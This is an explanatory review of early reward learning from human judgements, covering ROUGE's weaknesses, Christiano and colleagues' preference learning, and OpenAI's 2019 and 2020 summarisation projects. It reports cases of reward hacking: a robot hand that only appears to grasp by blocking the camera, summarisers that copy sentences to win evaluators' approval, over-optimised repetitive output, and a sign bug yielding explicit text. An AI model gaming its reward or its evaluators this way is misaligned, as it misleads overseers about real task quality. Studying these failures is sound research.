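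Chaganty and colleagues chose a three-level rating scale because workers' ratings varied more with five levels. Workers who gave a low rating also had to correct the summary, which made the ratings more consistent. Even so, different workers' ratings of the same summary varied about as much as true quality varied between summaries.

Measuring how much workers changed a summary produced about a third as much noise as asking them to rate it, relative to the differences between summaries. However, a correction cost about 40 cents and a rating about 15 cents, so a researcher could average 2.7 ratings for the price of one correction and reduce the noise by nearly the same amount.

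### How poorly ROUGE ranks individual summaries

Böhm and colleagues first checked how well 12 existing automatic scores predicted the ratings. Rank correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.33, with ROUGE-1 at 0.29. The best score compared the summary with the reference by meaning rather than wording.

They also measured how well each automatic score identified good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Between 56% and 61% of the summaries identified as good by the automatic scores did not meet this definition. Ties aside, at most two in five summaries could be good, so picking at random would have been wrong at least 60% of the time. ROUGE was therefore hardly better than guessing at identifying good summaries, which reinforcement learning needs it to do.

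The correlations were probably so low because the workers and ROUGE were measuring different things. The workers saw each summary without its article and judged the language. Anyone could mark down a summary that ended "It's the bottle. A bottle in the water bottle" without knowing the story, but the workers could not tell whether a fluent summary was accurate or had missed the main point. ROUGE mostly measures whether a summary covers the same content as the reference. Noise in the ratings cannot explain such low correlations, because averaging five ratings gives a reliability of about 0.83.

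ROUGE matches human ratings much more closely when people judge content and there are several references. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) tested it on summaries of sets of ten articles, with four references for each set. ROUGE had a rank correlation of between 0.63 and 0.69 with human scores for how much important information a summary contained.

Most large summarisation datasets, however, have only one reference per article, and a single reference is a poor guide even to content. *References Matter* (2025) scored several people's summaries of the same news articles against each other. The average ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two summaries share in the same order, was only about 29 out of 100. Switching to another equally plausible set of references often changed which summariser scored highest.

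For individual summaries, the same study found weak or no correlation between automatic scores and people's judgements of relevance, accuracy and language. The correlations were lower for recent language models than for older systems. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) also found weak or negative correlations for ROUGE and BLEU on most datasets, although ROUGE-1 worked well for patents. Even so, 79% of the recent summarisation papers surveyed in *References Matter* used ROUGE.

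### Two losses for the same ratings

Böhm and colleagues built a reward model that scores a summary using only the article and the summary itself, without a reference summary. BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text, turns each into a list of numbers. A small network with one hidden layer then combines the two lists into a single reward. The team trained only the small network, because 2,500 summaries were too few to adjust BERT as well.

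They trained the network in two ways. One used regression to predict each summary's average rating, with a squared-error loss. The other converted the ratings of each article's five summaries into ten pairs and used the Bradley–Terry loss.

Converting ratings into pairs discards information. If two summaries have average ratings of 0.4 and 0.6, the pair records only that the second is better, just as it would if the ratings were −1 and 1. The difference between 0.4 and 0.6 could be due to one worker changing one rating by a single step.

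The pairs nevertheless did slightly better on summaries kept out of training:

| Reward | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of its picks that were good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% |
| Learned by regression | 0.487 | 54% |
| Learned from pairs | 0.505 | 56% |

The advantage of pairs is small, and Böhm and colleagues claimed statistical significance only over models with a different design. But pairs also gave a higher rank correlation in the five other network designs they tried, by 0.007 to 0.059. This may be partly because the pair loss directly trains the model to put summaries in the right order, which is what rank correlation measures.

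This result concerns only the loss function. The evaluators rated summaries rather than comparing them, and the researchers made pairs from the ratings afterwards. The result therefore doesn't show that asking for comparisons is better than asking for ratings, which was the question in the Heidelberg translation study.

A later test with chatbot answers had the opposite result. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings, so researchers could train both kinds of reward model on the same answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used these data and found that regression beat the Bradley–Terry loss by a large margin, although the gap was much smaller for stronger language models. The two tests are not equivalent, because evaluators in the later one actually gave both ratings and comparisons. The comparisons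 also left out answers that evaluators could not tell apart, so the Bradley–Terry models had less to learn from.

### Better ratings with lower ROUGE

Böhm and colleagues used the reward learned from pairs to train two summarisers. The first was extractive, meaning that it copied whole sentences, and like the Darmstadt systems it trained a new policy for each article. They compared it with Refresh and ExtAbsRL, two extractive systems trained on ROUGE.

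The second summariser was abstractive, meaning it reworded its material. It used the full version of ExtAbsRL, in which one network selects sentences and another rephrases them. The learned reward was used to train only the selection network. Each sentence's reward was the difference between the summary's reward with and without that sentence. The rephrasing network had already learned by imitating human summaries and was not changed further.

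| Summariser | Reward used in training | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive, Böhm and colleagues | Learned, plus a bonus for opening sentences | 39.6 | 2.52 |
| Extractive, Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| Extractive, ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| Abstractive, ExtAbsRL | Learned | 39.2 | 2.20 |
| Abstractive, ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 |

In both groups, the summariser with the lowest ROUGE score had the highest human rating. Five people rated the extractive summaries of 30 articles, and three people rated the abstractive summaries of 20. The differences were statistically significant despite the small samples (p < 0.01).

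The abstractive test gives the clearer evidence, because the two versions differed mainly in their reward and the researchers kept the summaries to a similar length. The version trained on the learned reward was rated higher on 15 of the 20 articles, and the version trained on ROUGE on 3. Less repetition probably explains part of the improvement. Six of the ROUGE version's 20 summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the other version's. Repetition was one of the faults that the original crowd workers had looked for.

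The extractive result is harder to attribute to the human ratings. Besides the learned reward, the policy received a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. News articles usually put the most important information first, so the bonus supplied information about content that the crowd workers' ratings could not. Böhm and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by trying values between 0.1 and 0.9 and reading the resulting summaries, so their judgement also shaped the reward. They did not report human ratings for a version without the bonus.

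They emphasised that 2,500 rated summaries had been enough, whereas competing systems learned from 287,000 articles with reference summaries. The comparison is fair for the extractive system, but the abstractive one still depended on reference summaries because its rephrasing network had learned from them.

That network also made factual errors. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time for a fight after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Workers who never saw the articles could not have penalised such errors, so a reward model trained on their ratings had no examples of them to learn from.

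The learned reward also performed poorly on a different kind of summary. When Gao and colleagues applied it to summaries of ten articles at a time, its rank correlation with the human scores for content was −0.001 on one dataset and 0.043 on another. They attributed this to the reward being designed for single articles, but the ratings it was trained on had also never covered content. Böhm and colleagues thought a reward only has to separate the best summaries from the rest on the task it was made for, and they had not intended theirs as a general measure of quality.

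Their policies could only choose among sentences that journalists had written, so they had few opportunities to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The summarisers OpenAI was training at about the same time generated every word, which gave them far more ways to earn a high reward for a bad summary.

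## OpenAI's first attempt in 2019, and the models that learned to copy

OpenAI's first summarisers could generate any sentence, but after training on 60,000 human choices between summaries, they mostly copied sentences from the text they were summarising. Evaluators strongly preferred these copies to summaries written by people, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better.

### Choosing between video clips

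The method came from research on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to control robots and play Atari games without seeing the score. An evaluator watched two one- or two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and chose the better one or called them equal. A reward model assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula used the two clips' total rewards to predict the evaluator's choice. The policy trained on the model's rewards while evaluators kept comparing new clips.

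The team assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 5%, so a single careless answer can't add more than −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the reward model's loss. The plain Bradley–Terry loss has no such upper limit.

On eight robot tasks, policies trained on 700 human choices per task did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices for each game. On the racing game Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the game's own score, because evaluators gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. On Qbert, the policy never got past the first level. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. The researchers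 spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the resulting backflip as much less elegant.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because they found these more consistent than scores, though they published no measurements of this. They also tested the two formats with a simulated evaluator that made no mistakes. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had reduced the scores to little more than whether they were positive or negative, neither format was consistently better.

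Two of their failures later recurred with text. When evaluators judged clips only at the start of training, a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which made it look as if the hand was holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth.

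### The same method with a language model

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the robots with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They gave it two kinds of task. In the style tasks, it continued an excerpt from a book for up to 24 tokens, and evaluators chose the happiest continuation or the one with the most vivid physical description. In the summarisation tasks, it summarised a Reddit post or a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail in up to 75 tokens. GPT-2 had no special training in summarising, so the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the text and let it continue.

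Evaluators hired through the company Scale AI saw four outputs and picked the best. The reward model's loss for one such choice is

L = −log( exp(r_b) / Σ exp(rᵢ) ),

where r_b is the reward of the chosen text and the sum covers all four. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) If all four rewards are equal, the predicted probability of each choice is 25%. If one text's reward is higher than the others' by 1, its probability is 48%. A choice of this kind shows that one text beat three others, but it gives no information about the order of those three.

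The reward model was a second copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a single number. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to save computation by using one network as both policy and reward model, but the policy trained on far more texts than people had judged. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks meant training it on the same judgements many times, and it overfitted to them.

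A KL penalty kept the policy close to the starting model. With a fixed penalty weight β, training runs that differed only in their random numbers could end up at quite different distances from the start, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose the distance they wanted and adjusted β after each batch of texts:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2
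new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

If the target KL divergence is 10 and the policy has drifted to 15, e would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 batches to double, out of about 2,000 in a run. The targets were 10 for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, while β stayed fixed for summaries. Over 24 tokens, a KL divergence of 10 means the policy's chosen tokens were typically about 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model.

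In their main summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected judgements *online*, asking evaluators about the current policy's texts throughout training. The number of judgements they wanted by the time the policy had practised on n texts was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²),

where N₀ is the number collected before training, N the final total and T the two million practice texts. Halfway through, this gives three-quarters of the judgements still to come after N₀. Christiano and colleagues had also asked for more judgements early on, to get a good reward model from the start while keeping some judgements for later behaviour. If the evaluators fell behind schedule, training paused. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time from the original GPT-2 and on all the judgements so far.

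### Why OpenAI stopped asking for scores

In an earlier version of the project, Ziegler and colleagues asked evaluators to score each text from 1 to 10. In principle, a score can carry more information than a choice between texts. The researchers dropped the scores mainly because they could not tell which evaluators were doing a good job.

Two good evaluators often used the scale differently. Their scores rose and fell together, but one person's move from 6 to 7 might correspond to another's move from 4 to 7. Standardising the scores, as the Heidelberg translation study did, can't fully correct a scale that one person stretches in the middle and squeezes at the top.

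Scores also bunched together, which made cheating easy. If careful evaluators give nearly every decent text a 7 or an 8, someone who enters 7 every time without reading will almost always be within a point of them, and may pass a check that compares evaluators' scores. When evaluators instead pick the best of four texts, someone who always picks the first will match a careful evaluator only a quarter of the time.

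The third problem arose from collecting judgements during training. As the policy changed, evaluators got used to its new output and their scores drifted. A summary that earned a 7 in the first week might earn a 5 after evaluators had seen hundreds of better ones. A reward model trained on both sets of scores would underrate the improvement.

Choosing the best of four texts avoids drifting scores, but if all four come from the current policy, the choice can't show whether the policy has improved. Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this by showing evaluators, at regular intervals, two texts from the starting model and two from the current policy. They did this to track progress, but they also added the choices to the reward model's training data, which then included comparisons between old and new texts.

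None of this proves that comparisons are more reliable than scores, because Ziegler and colleagues published no agreement figures for the 1-to-10 version. In tests with artificial judgements, they found comparisons "almost as useful" as scores, which suggests that scores would be slightly better if evaluators were perfect. They argued for comparisons on the grounds that real evaluators need checking and comparisons are easier to check.

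### Five thousand choices for a change of style

The style tasks went well. Ziegler and colleagues tested each policy on 1,024 excerpts, with three evaluators per excerpt and the majority deciding. After training on 5,000 choices, the policy beat the starting model on 88% of excerpts when evaluators wanted happy text and on 86% when they wanted vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices made little difference, as evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the 5,000-choice one on only 52% of excerpts for happiness and 53% for description.

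The researchers also trained a policy without human choices, using a program that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative text. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of excerpts. The program had learned how satisfied customers write about products, which is quite different from how a novel describes a happy moment.

One excerpt in the paper ends with three people approaching a senior constable at a police station counter. In all three of the trained policy's sample continuations, the officer smiles at them, which is a reasonable way to make a 24-token continuation more positive. When the team removed the KL penalty in a test with the Amazon program, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

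### Summaries that evaluators preferred

For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 choices. They compared the model trained on these choices with GPT-2 before this training, a version trained to imitate the reference summaries, and a version trained first to imitate those summaries and then on 60,000 choices. They also included a simple summariser that copies the first three sentences of the text.

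| Opponent | Wins for the policy trained on choices alone, Reddit | Wins, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 96% | 91% |
| Imitation of reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation, then human choices | 80% | 74% |
| The reference summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Evaluators much preferred the policy trained on sixty thousand human choices to the human-written reference summaries, but they liked a rule that needs no training even more. Ziegler and colleagues called the win over the reference summaries worrisome and examined what the policy was writing. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source; the rest were copied. The researchers also read each model's summaries of 30 posts and 30 articles and counted how many made only statements the source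 supported.

| Summariser | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human choices alone | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

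The policy produced each copied sentence one token at a time. Some earlier summarisers had a special mechanism for copying, but nothing in this network's design encouraged it.

Ziegler and colleagues called their policies "smart copiers" because the policies varied which sentences they copied. The news summariser began with the article's first three words 78% of the time. When an article opened with a label and a colon, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown", the summariser copied those first three words only 1.4% of the time. The Reddit summariser likewise skipped openings such as "hi" and "okay". However, GPT-2 already skipped them before this training, so the human choices may have taught the policy only to copy.

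Models that used their own words often got the facts wrong. They swapped people's names or combined two sentences into a claim found in neither. Training on human choices after imitation raised the number of accurate summaries only from 8 to 11 out of 30 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 out of 30 on news, differences that could easily be due to chance. This version had the highest average ROUGE score on both datasets, but evaluators clearly preferred the copying policy's summaries.

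It is unclear why the version that had first learned by imitation copied so much less. On news, it copied twice as often as plain GPT-2 before training on human ratings and less than a third as often afterwards, so the training did not simply amplify the copying each model already did.

### An easy way to be accurate, or a quick way to judge

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. According to one, the evaluators were following their instructions, which described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as containing information that wasn't in the text. The instructions for news also included a warning against quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. Nothing in them discouraged copying. GPT-2's own wording was usually false, while the sentences it happened to copy were true, so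 evaluators who cared about accuracy would keep choosing the copies, and the policy learned to produce more of them.

This explains why copying beat the other models, but not why it beat the reference summaries. OpenAI reported that its researchers had found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Yet evaluators preferred even the first three sentences of the original text to the reference summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

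The other explanation is that evaluators were saving time. They could check a copied summary by finding the sentence in the post, whereas checking a reworded one meant reading the post and judging whether the meaning was the same. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". An evaluator who follows it will reject an accurate reference summary, and a reward model trained on thousands of such choices will learn the same rule. The policy then did well on what evaluators could check at a glance, as the robot hand in front of the camera had.

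The shortcut fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly, and evaluators may have had better reasons for some of their choices. One news article was about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane stuck in China. The 27-word reference summary said that the plane was stuck there and was trying to prove the power of renewable energy. The copying policy's 50-word summary added that bad weather was to blame and that an overnight stop had turned into two and a half weeks. A conscientious evaluator could prefer the second summary because it told them more. Evaluators chose among four texts without giving reasons, so the data can't distinguish this preference from laziness.

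### Who agreed with whom

To check the quality of the judgements, the researchers had five evaluators answer 5% of the questions. Two authors then answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same text out of four.

| Pair | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two evaluators | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
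| An author and an evaluator | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text assigns some of these numbers differently, giving 38% and 46% as the authors' agreement with evaluators. The table is probably right, since it lists every pairing separately with a margin of error.

The difference matters for the story about shortcuts. In the table's version, evaluators judging summaries agreed with each other more often than with the authors, while those judging happy continuations agreed more often with the authors. This would be expected if evaluators of summaries shared a standard that the authors did not, but the margins are too wide to be sure. The authors only judged texts from GPT-2 before training, when copying was still rare, so the table probably understates how far the two groups had diverged by the end.

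The table also shows that a low agreement rate is a poor guide to whether training will work. Evaluators agreed less on happy continuations than on summaries, but the happy continuations were the success. Random errors largely cancel out over 5,000 choices, but if evaluators agree because they all look for copied sentences, collecting 60,000 choices only teaches the reward model that rule more thoroughly.

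Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with one another on nearly four in ten questions, although they had written the instructions and were trying to be consistent. They thought the task itself was partly to blame. The four summaries on offer often had different faults, so even someone who could judge accuracy, repetition and coverage separately had to decide which fault was worst. They suggested asking evaluators to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, because this would make honest evaluators easier to recognise. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst problem may still agree that each has pointed out a real one. Early chatbot researchers had also asked for corrections, but mainly to show the policy a better answer.

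### Judging the current policy's texts

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a summariser *offline*, using 60,000 choices between texts that GPT-2 had written before training began. Few of the texts used to train its reward model therefore resembled those the policy wrote later. When the team read the offline summariser's output, they found it was often inaccurate.

Evaluators preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table of results. The introduction gives 71% for Reddit without explaining the difference. The table's figures are weaker evidence than they look, because training runs varied so much. On Reddit, the policy trained online on 30,000 choices beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. On news, the policy trained on only 15,000 choices beat the one trained on 60,000 by 53% to 47%. More data is unlikely to have made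 the policies worse, so these gaps are probably noise, and the Reddit gap is nearly as large as the advantage of online collection. The online version also scored three points higher on average ROUGE for news, but Ziegler and colleagues warned in a footnote that this might be largely noise too.

For the style tasks, online and offline data collection worked equally well. Those tasks needed few human judgements, possibly because a language model can already tell happy text from sad text.

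Later research gives more support to fresh judgements. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a comparison by Tang and colleagues in which online methods produced better text, mainly because their training data covered what the current policy was writing. Policies trained offline were better at predicting which of two texts people would prefer but worse at writing good ones, and using a larger model did not close the gap. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that a policy's mistakes in ranking texts are harder to see when the comparisons are fixed in advance.

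Online collection was difficult because it tied together gathering judgements, training the reward model and training the policy, and a bug in any of them could ruin the whole run. The quality of the judgements suffered most. Scale AI had to return each answer within about half an hour, which left little time to check it. By the time Scale identified a careless evaluator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers often discovered that quality had fallen only after a run had finished.

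Scale's checks on its freelancers also grew weaker as training went on. A few trusted evaluators first answered a large number of questions, and Scale mixed those on which several of them agreed into the freelancers' work as hidden tests. The test questions all used texts that GPT-2 had produced before this training began. At first they looked like every other question, but once the policy started copying, its summaries looked different from those in the tests, so a freelancer could in principle have recognised the tests and taken care only over them. A freelancer who always chose the copied summary might have passed even without taking care, because the copies in the test texts were usually accurate.

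Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality had limited their results most. They planned to switch to collecting judgements in batches. They would gather a large set, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then gather another set from the new policy. This would keep the judgements reasonably fresh and leave days instead of minutes to check them. Li and colleagues had already found that updating in batches did little harm to their question-answering program. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes batches as the usual practice, because asking people for judgements continuously is expensive.

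### Trying to repeat the results

OpenAI released its code for offline training with a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that a rewritten version matched the original's progress on the style tasks almost exactly. Summarisation was much less stable. The reward rose, but the policy did not become a smart copier. Given a long post about family quarrels and a pregnancy, it kept repeating "We're dating now" and earned a reward of 2.09, about two standard deviations above the starting model's average. This was an obvious case of over-optimisation. Because the released code covered only offline training, the failure doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but it suggests that such a policy could end up doing something other than copying.

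*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt, from November 2019 to January 2020, to improve computer-written folk tunes. Its author collected about 7,400 ratings in batches over 23 rounds of training and sampling. In a blind test, the trained policy's tunes won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, so training had no clear effect. The author suspected that there were too few ratings, since OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 for its harder tasks. The author also found the reward model easy to fool.

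That project also ran into a rule unrelated to human judgement. OpenAI's researchers had wanted each continuation to end with a complete sentence, to make the evaluators' job easier, so their code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any text without a full stop in the right place. Written music has no full stops, so every tune earned −1, regardless of the reward model's score, until the author found the rule and removed it.

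### A reversed sign

One night during the project, a training run went wrong in an unusual way. While reorganising the code, somebody had introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that the policy was learning to write what evaluators would like least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because reversing the policy's whole reward, r − β log(π/ρ), turns the KL penalty into a bonus for abandoning ordinary English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. OpenAI's description implies that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left the policy maximising

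−r − β log(π/ρ).

The best policy for this reward is proportional to ρ · exp(−r/β), which is ordinary, fluent text reweighted towards what people rate lowest. OpenAI never published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a video about the incident, suggests somebody may have deleted a single minus sign.

The instructions for choosing happy continuations told evaluators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished.

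The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites the incident as a reason to worry that a similar error in a far more powerful system could be catastrophic. The incident does show that a safeguard against nonsense can make a reversed goal more harmful by keeping the output fluent. It is weaker evidence about undetected errors, since anyone who read this policy's output would have seen at once that something was wrong.

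Evaluators probably did read the obscene text, but they were asked only to pick the best of four continuations and had no way to report a problem. If all four were obscene, an evaluator could only pick the least bad, and that choice looked like any other in the data. The abandoned scale from 1 to 10 would have exposed the problem, because the average score would have fallen sharply. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, so that any evaluator could have stopped the training.

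## OpenAI's second attempt in 2020, and the effort to get better labels

A year after the copying models, several of the same researchers tried summarisation again. According to OpenAI, evaluators in the first project had often approved of summaries that the researchers found only average, and the policy had learned from that approval. Stiennon and colleagues therefore spent much of the new project teaching people to judge summaries.

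The researchers also changed other things, which makes the results harder to interpret. The policies had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million, and they learned to imitate reference summaries before reinforcement learning began. Evaluators chose between two summaries instead of four, and the team collected their choices in large batches, as it had planned after the first project. The researchers trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the first few sentences of a news article gives a summary that is hard to beat. They used reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two-thirds of the posts came from forums on dating and relationships.

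### Teaching people to judge summaries

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few evaluators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. OpenAI eventually hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The work went as follows:

1. New evaluators completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
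2. In the real work, evaluators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to say.
3. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, which ran from confidence that A was better to confidence that B was better.
4. Each evaluator got 10–20% of their questions from a pool that other people also answered. The researchers used these to calculate agreement rates and showed evaluators where they had disagreed.
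5. From time to time the researchers answered questions themselves and measured how often each evaluator agreed with them. They fired the evaluators who performed worst.

Evaluators earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per summary, so they had less reason to rush. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video. The website also let them explain a choice or raise a concern, which would have helped on the night in 2019 when the policy began producing obscene text.

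Writing down an interpretation of the summary before seeing the post helps evaluators notice ambiguities that they might miss if they read the post first. One Reddit user's own summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which might suggest that he had just left a long relationship. In the post, he explains that this is his first date ever, although he has had a girlfriend for three years. This step also made the suspected shortcut of 2019 harder to use, because evaluators had to think about what a summary meant before they could look for its sentences in the post.

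The nine-point scale recorded which summary an evaluator preferred and how confidently. The researchers trained the reward model only on the preference, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a confident one. They used the confidence levels to pick the best of several trained reward models. For each evaluator, they found the level above which that person's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time, and they compared the models using only choices above that level.

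To evaluate finished policies, people scored individual summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, following written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. A summary with even a small detail that was not in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. The team did not train the reward model on these scores.

Absolute scores had drifted in the 2019 project as evaluators got used to better summaries. Standards can drift in comparisons too, so in most batches OpenAI had evaluators compare some reference summaries with summaries from an imitation-trained model. Their preference between the two stayed roughly constant, so their standards probably hadn't changed much.

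### Agreement with the researchers

For summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, evaluators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 2019 figures came from choices among four texts, where two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% for choices between two. The corrected columns below show each figure's margin over chance as a share of the largest possible margin.

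| Pair | 2019, four texts | Corrected | 2020, two texts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and an evaluator | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Even after the correction, the two tasks are not equivalent. One asked people to pick the best of four summaries and the other the better of two, and the summaries came from different models. In 2020 the team also left out comparisons where either person had no preference. People forced to choose would have disagreed most often on those pairs, so leaving them out raises agreement.

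Most of the increase in the first row probably came from evaluators learning the researchers' standard. Easier questions should also have made the researchers agree with each other more, but after correction their agreement hardly changed.

The 77% is higher than the average. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that, across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, evaluators agreed with researchers 73% of the time, or 0.46 after correction. The rate ranged from about 65%, for the weakest evaluators judging two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85%, for the best evaluators comparing a model's summary with the reference. Surprisingly, the 77% is also higher than the rate at which researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error (2 points for the 77% and 4 for the researchers' rate) are wide enough for this to be chance.

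The researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison with each other, so much of their disagreement was not a fixed difference in taste. One may have missed a detail that the other pointed out, or may have given way. Their answers are no longer independent after a discussion, so 95% cannot be compared directly with 73%.

### Why three votes helped so little

Evaluators agreed with each other on 72% of training comparisons. Where enough people had judged the same pair, the researchers tried using the majority choice of three evaluators instead of one evaluator's choice, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

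This seems a small gain for three times the work. If the researchers were always right and each evaluator was independently right 72% of the time, a majority of three would be right 81% of the time. But the researchers often disagreed with each other, so they can't always have been right.

A rough calculation can allow for this. Suppose every pair has a better summary, and each researcher identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

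q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q ≈ 0.84.

An evaluator who is right with probability p agrees with a researcher at a rate of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.82.

A majority of three such evaluators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.92. Substituting 0.92 for p in the second formula gives an agreement rate of about 78%, close to the 77% the team measured.

On these assumptions, the majority vote improved accuracy by about ten points but raised agreement with the researchers by only about six, because even a perfect evaluator would have agreed with a researcher just 84% of the time. The assumptions also predict that two evaluators would agree 71% of the time, which is also close to the measured 72%.

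This calculation is only an illustration. The 73% came from one group of summaries and the 72% from a wider one. Some pairs are harder than others, so people tend to make mistakes on the same ones, which makes a majority vote less useful. Some pairs may have no better summary, because people have different ideas of what a summary is for.

The team usually collected one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs. In its experiments with dataset size, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, collecting three votes per pair, and therefore covering a third as many pairs, would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. The researchers did not measure how much of this loss the cleaner judgements would have offset.

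### Keeping the doubtful judgements

The researchers also tried discarding the weakest judgements. Choices that evaluators had made with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was still more accurate with them than without them. Leaving out the evaluators who agreed least with others did not help either, much as filtering had not helped in the Heidelberg translation study.

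Random mistakes make a preference look weaker without reversing it. Suppose 80% of careful evaluators would choose summary A over summary B. If every evaluator guesses 30% of the time, A's share falls to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%. The reward model will underestimate the gap between the two summaries but still rank them correctly. But discarding judgements reduces the variety of summaries that the reward model learns from.

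This reasoning does not apply to a mistake that many evaluators share, such as the suspected shortcut of 2019. Filtering by agreement would have missed shared mistakes, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. Training, feedback and discussion were meant to prevent them.

### Better summaries of Reddit posts

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. According to the published counts, one of the two summaries was the reference in just over two-fifths of them, and nearly a quarter included at least one summary from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore trained on some of the output of trained policies, unlike the offline reward model of 2019, which was trained only on texts from before reinforcement learning began.

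Evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. An imitation-trained model ten times larger won only 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 70% of the time. On the seven-point scale, 45% of its summaries got a perfect overall score, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The policy was ahead on every quality, with the largest gain in coverage.

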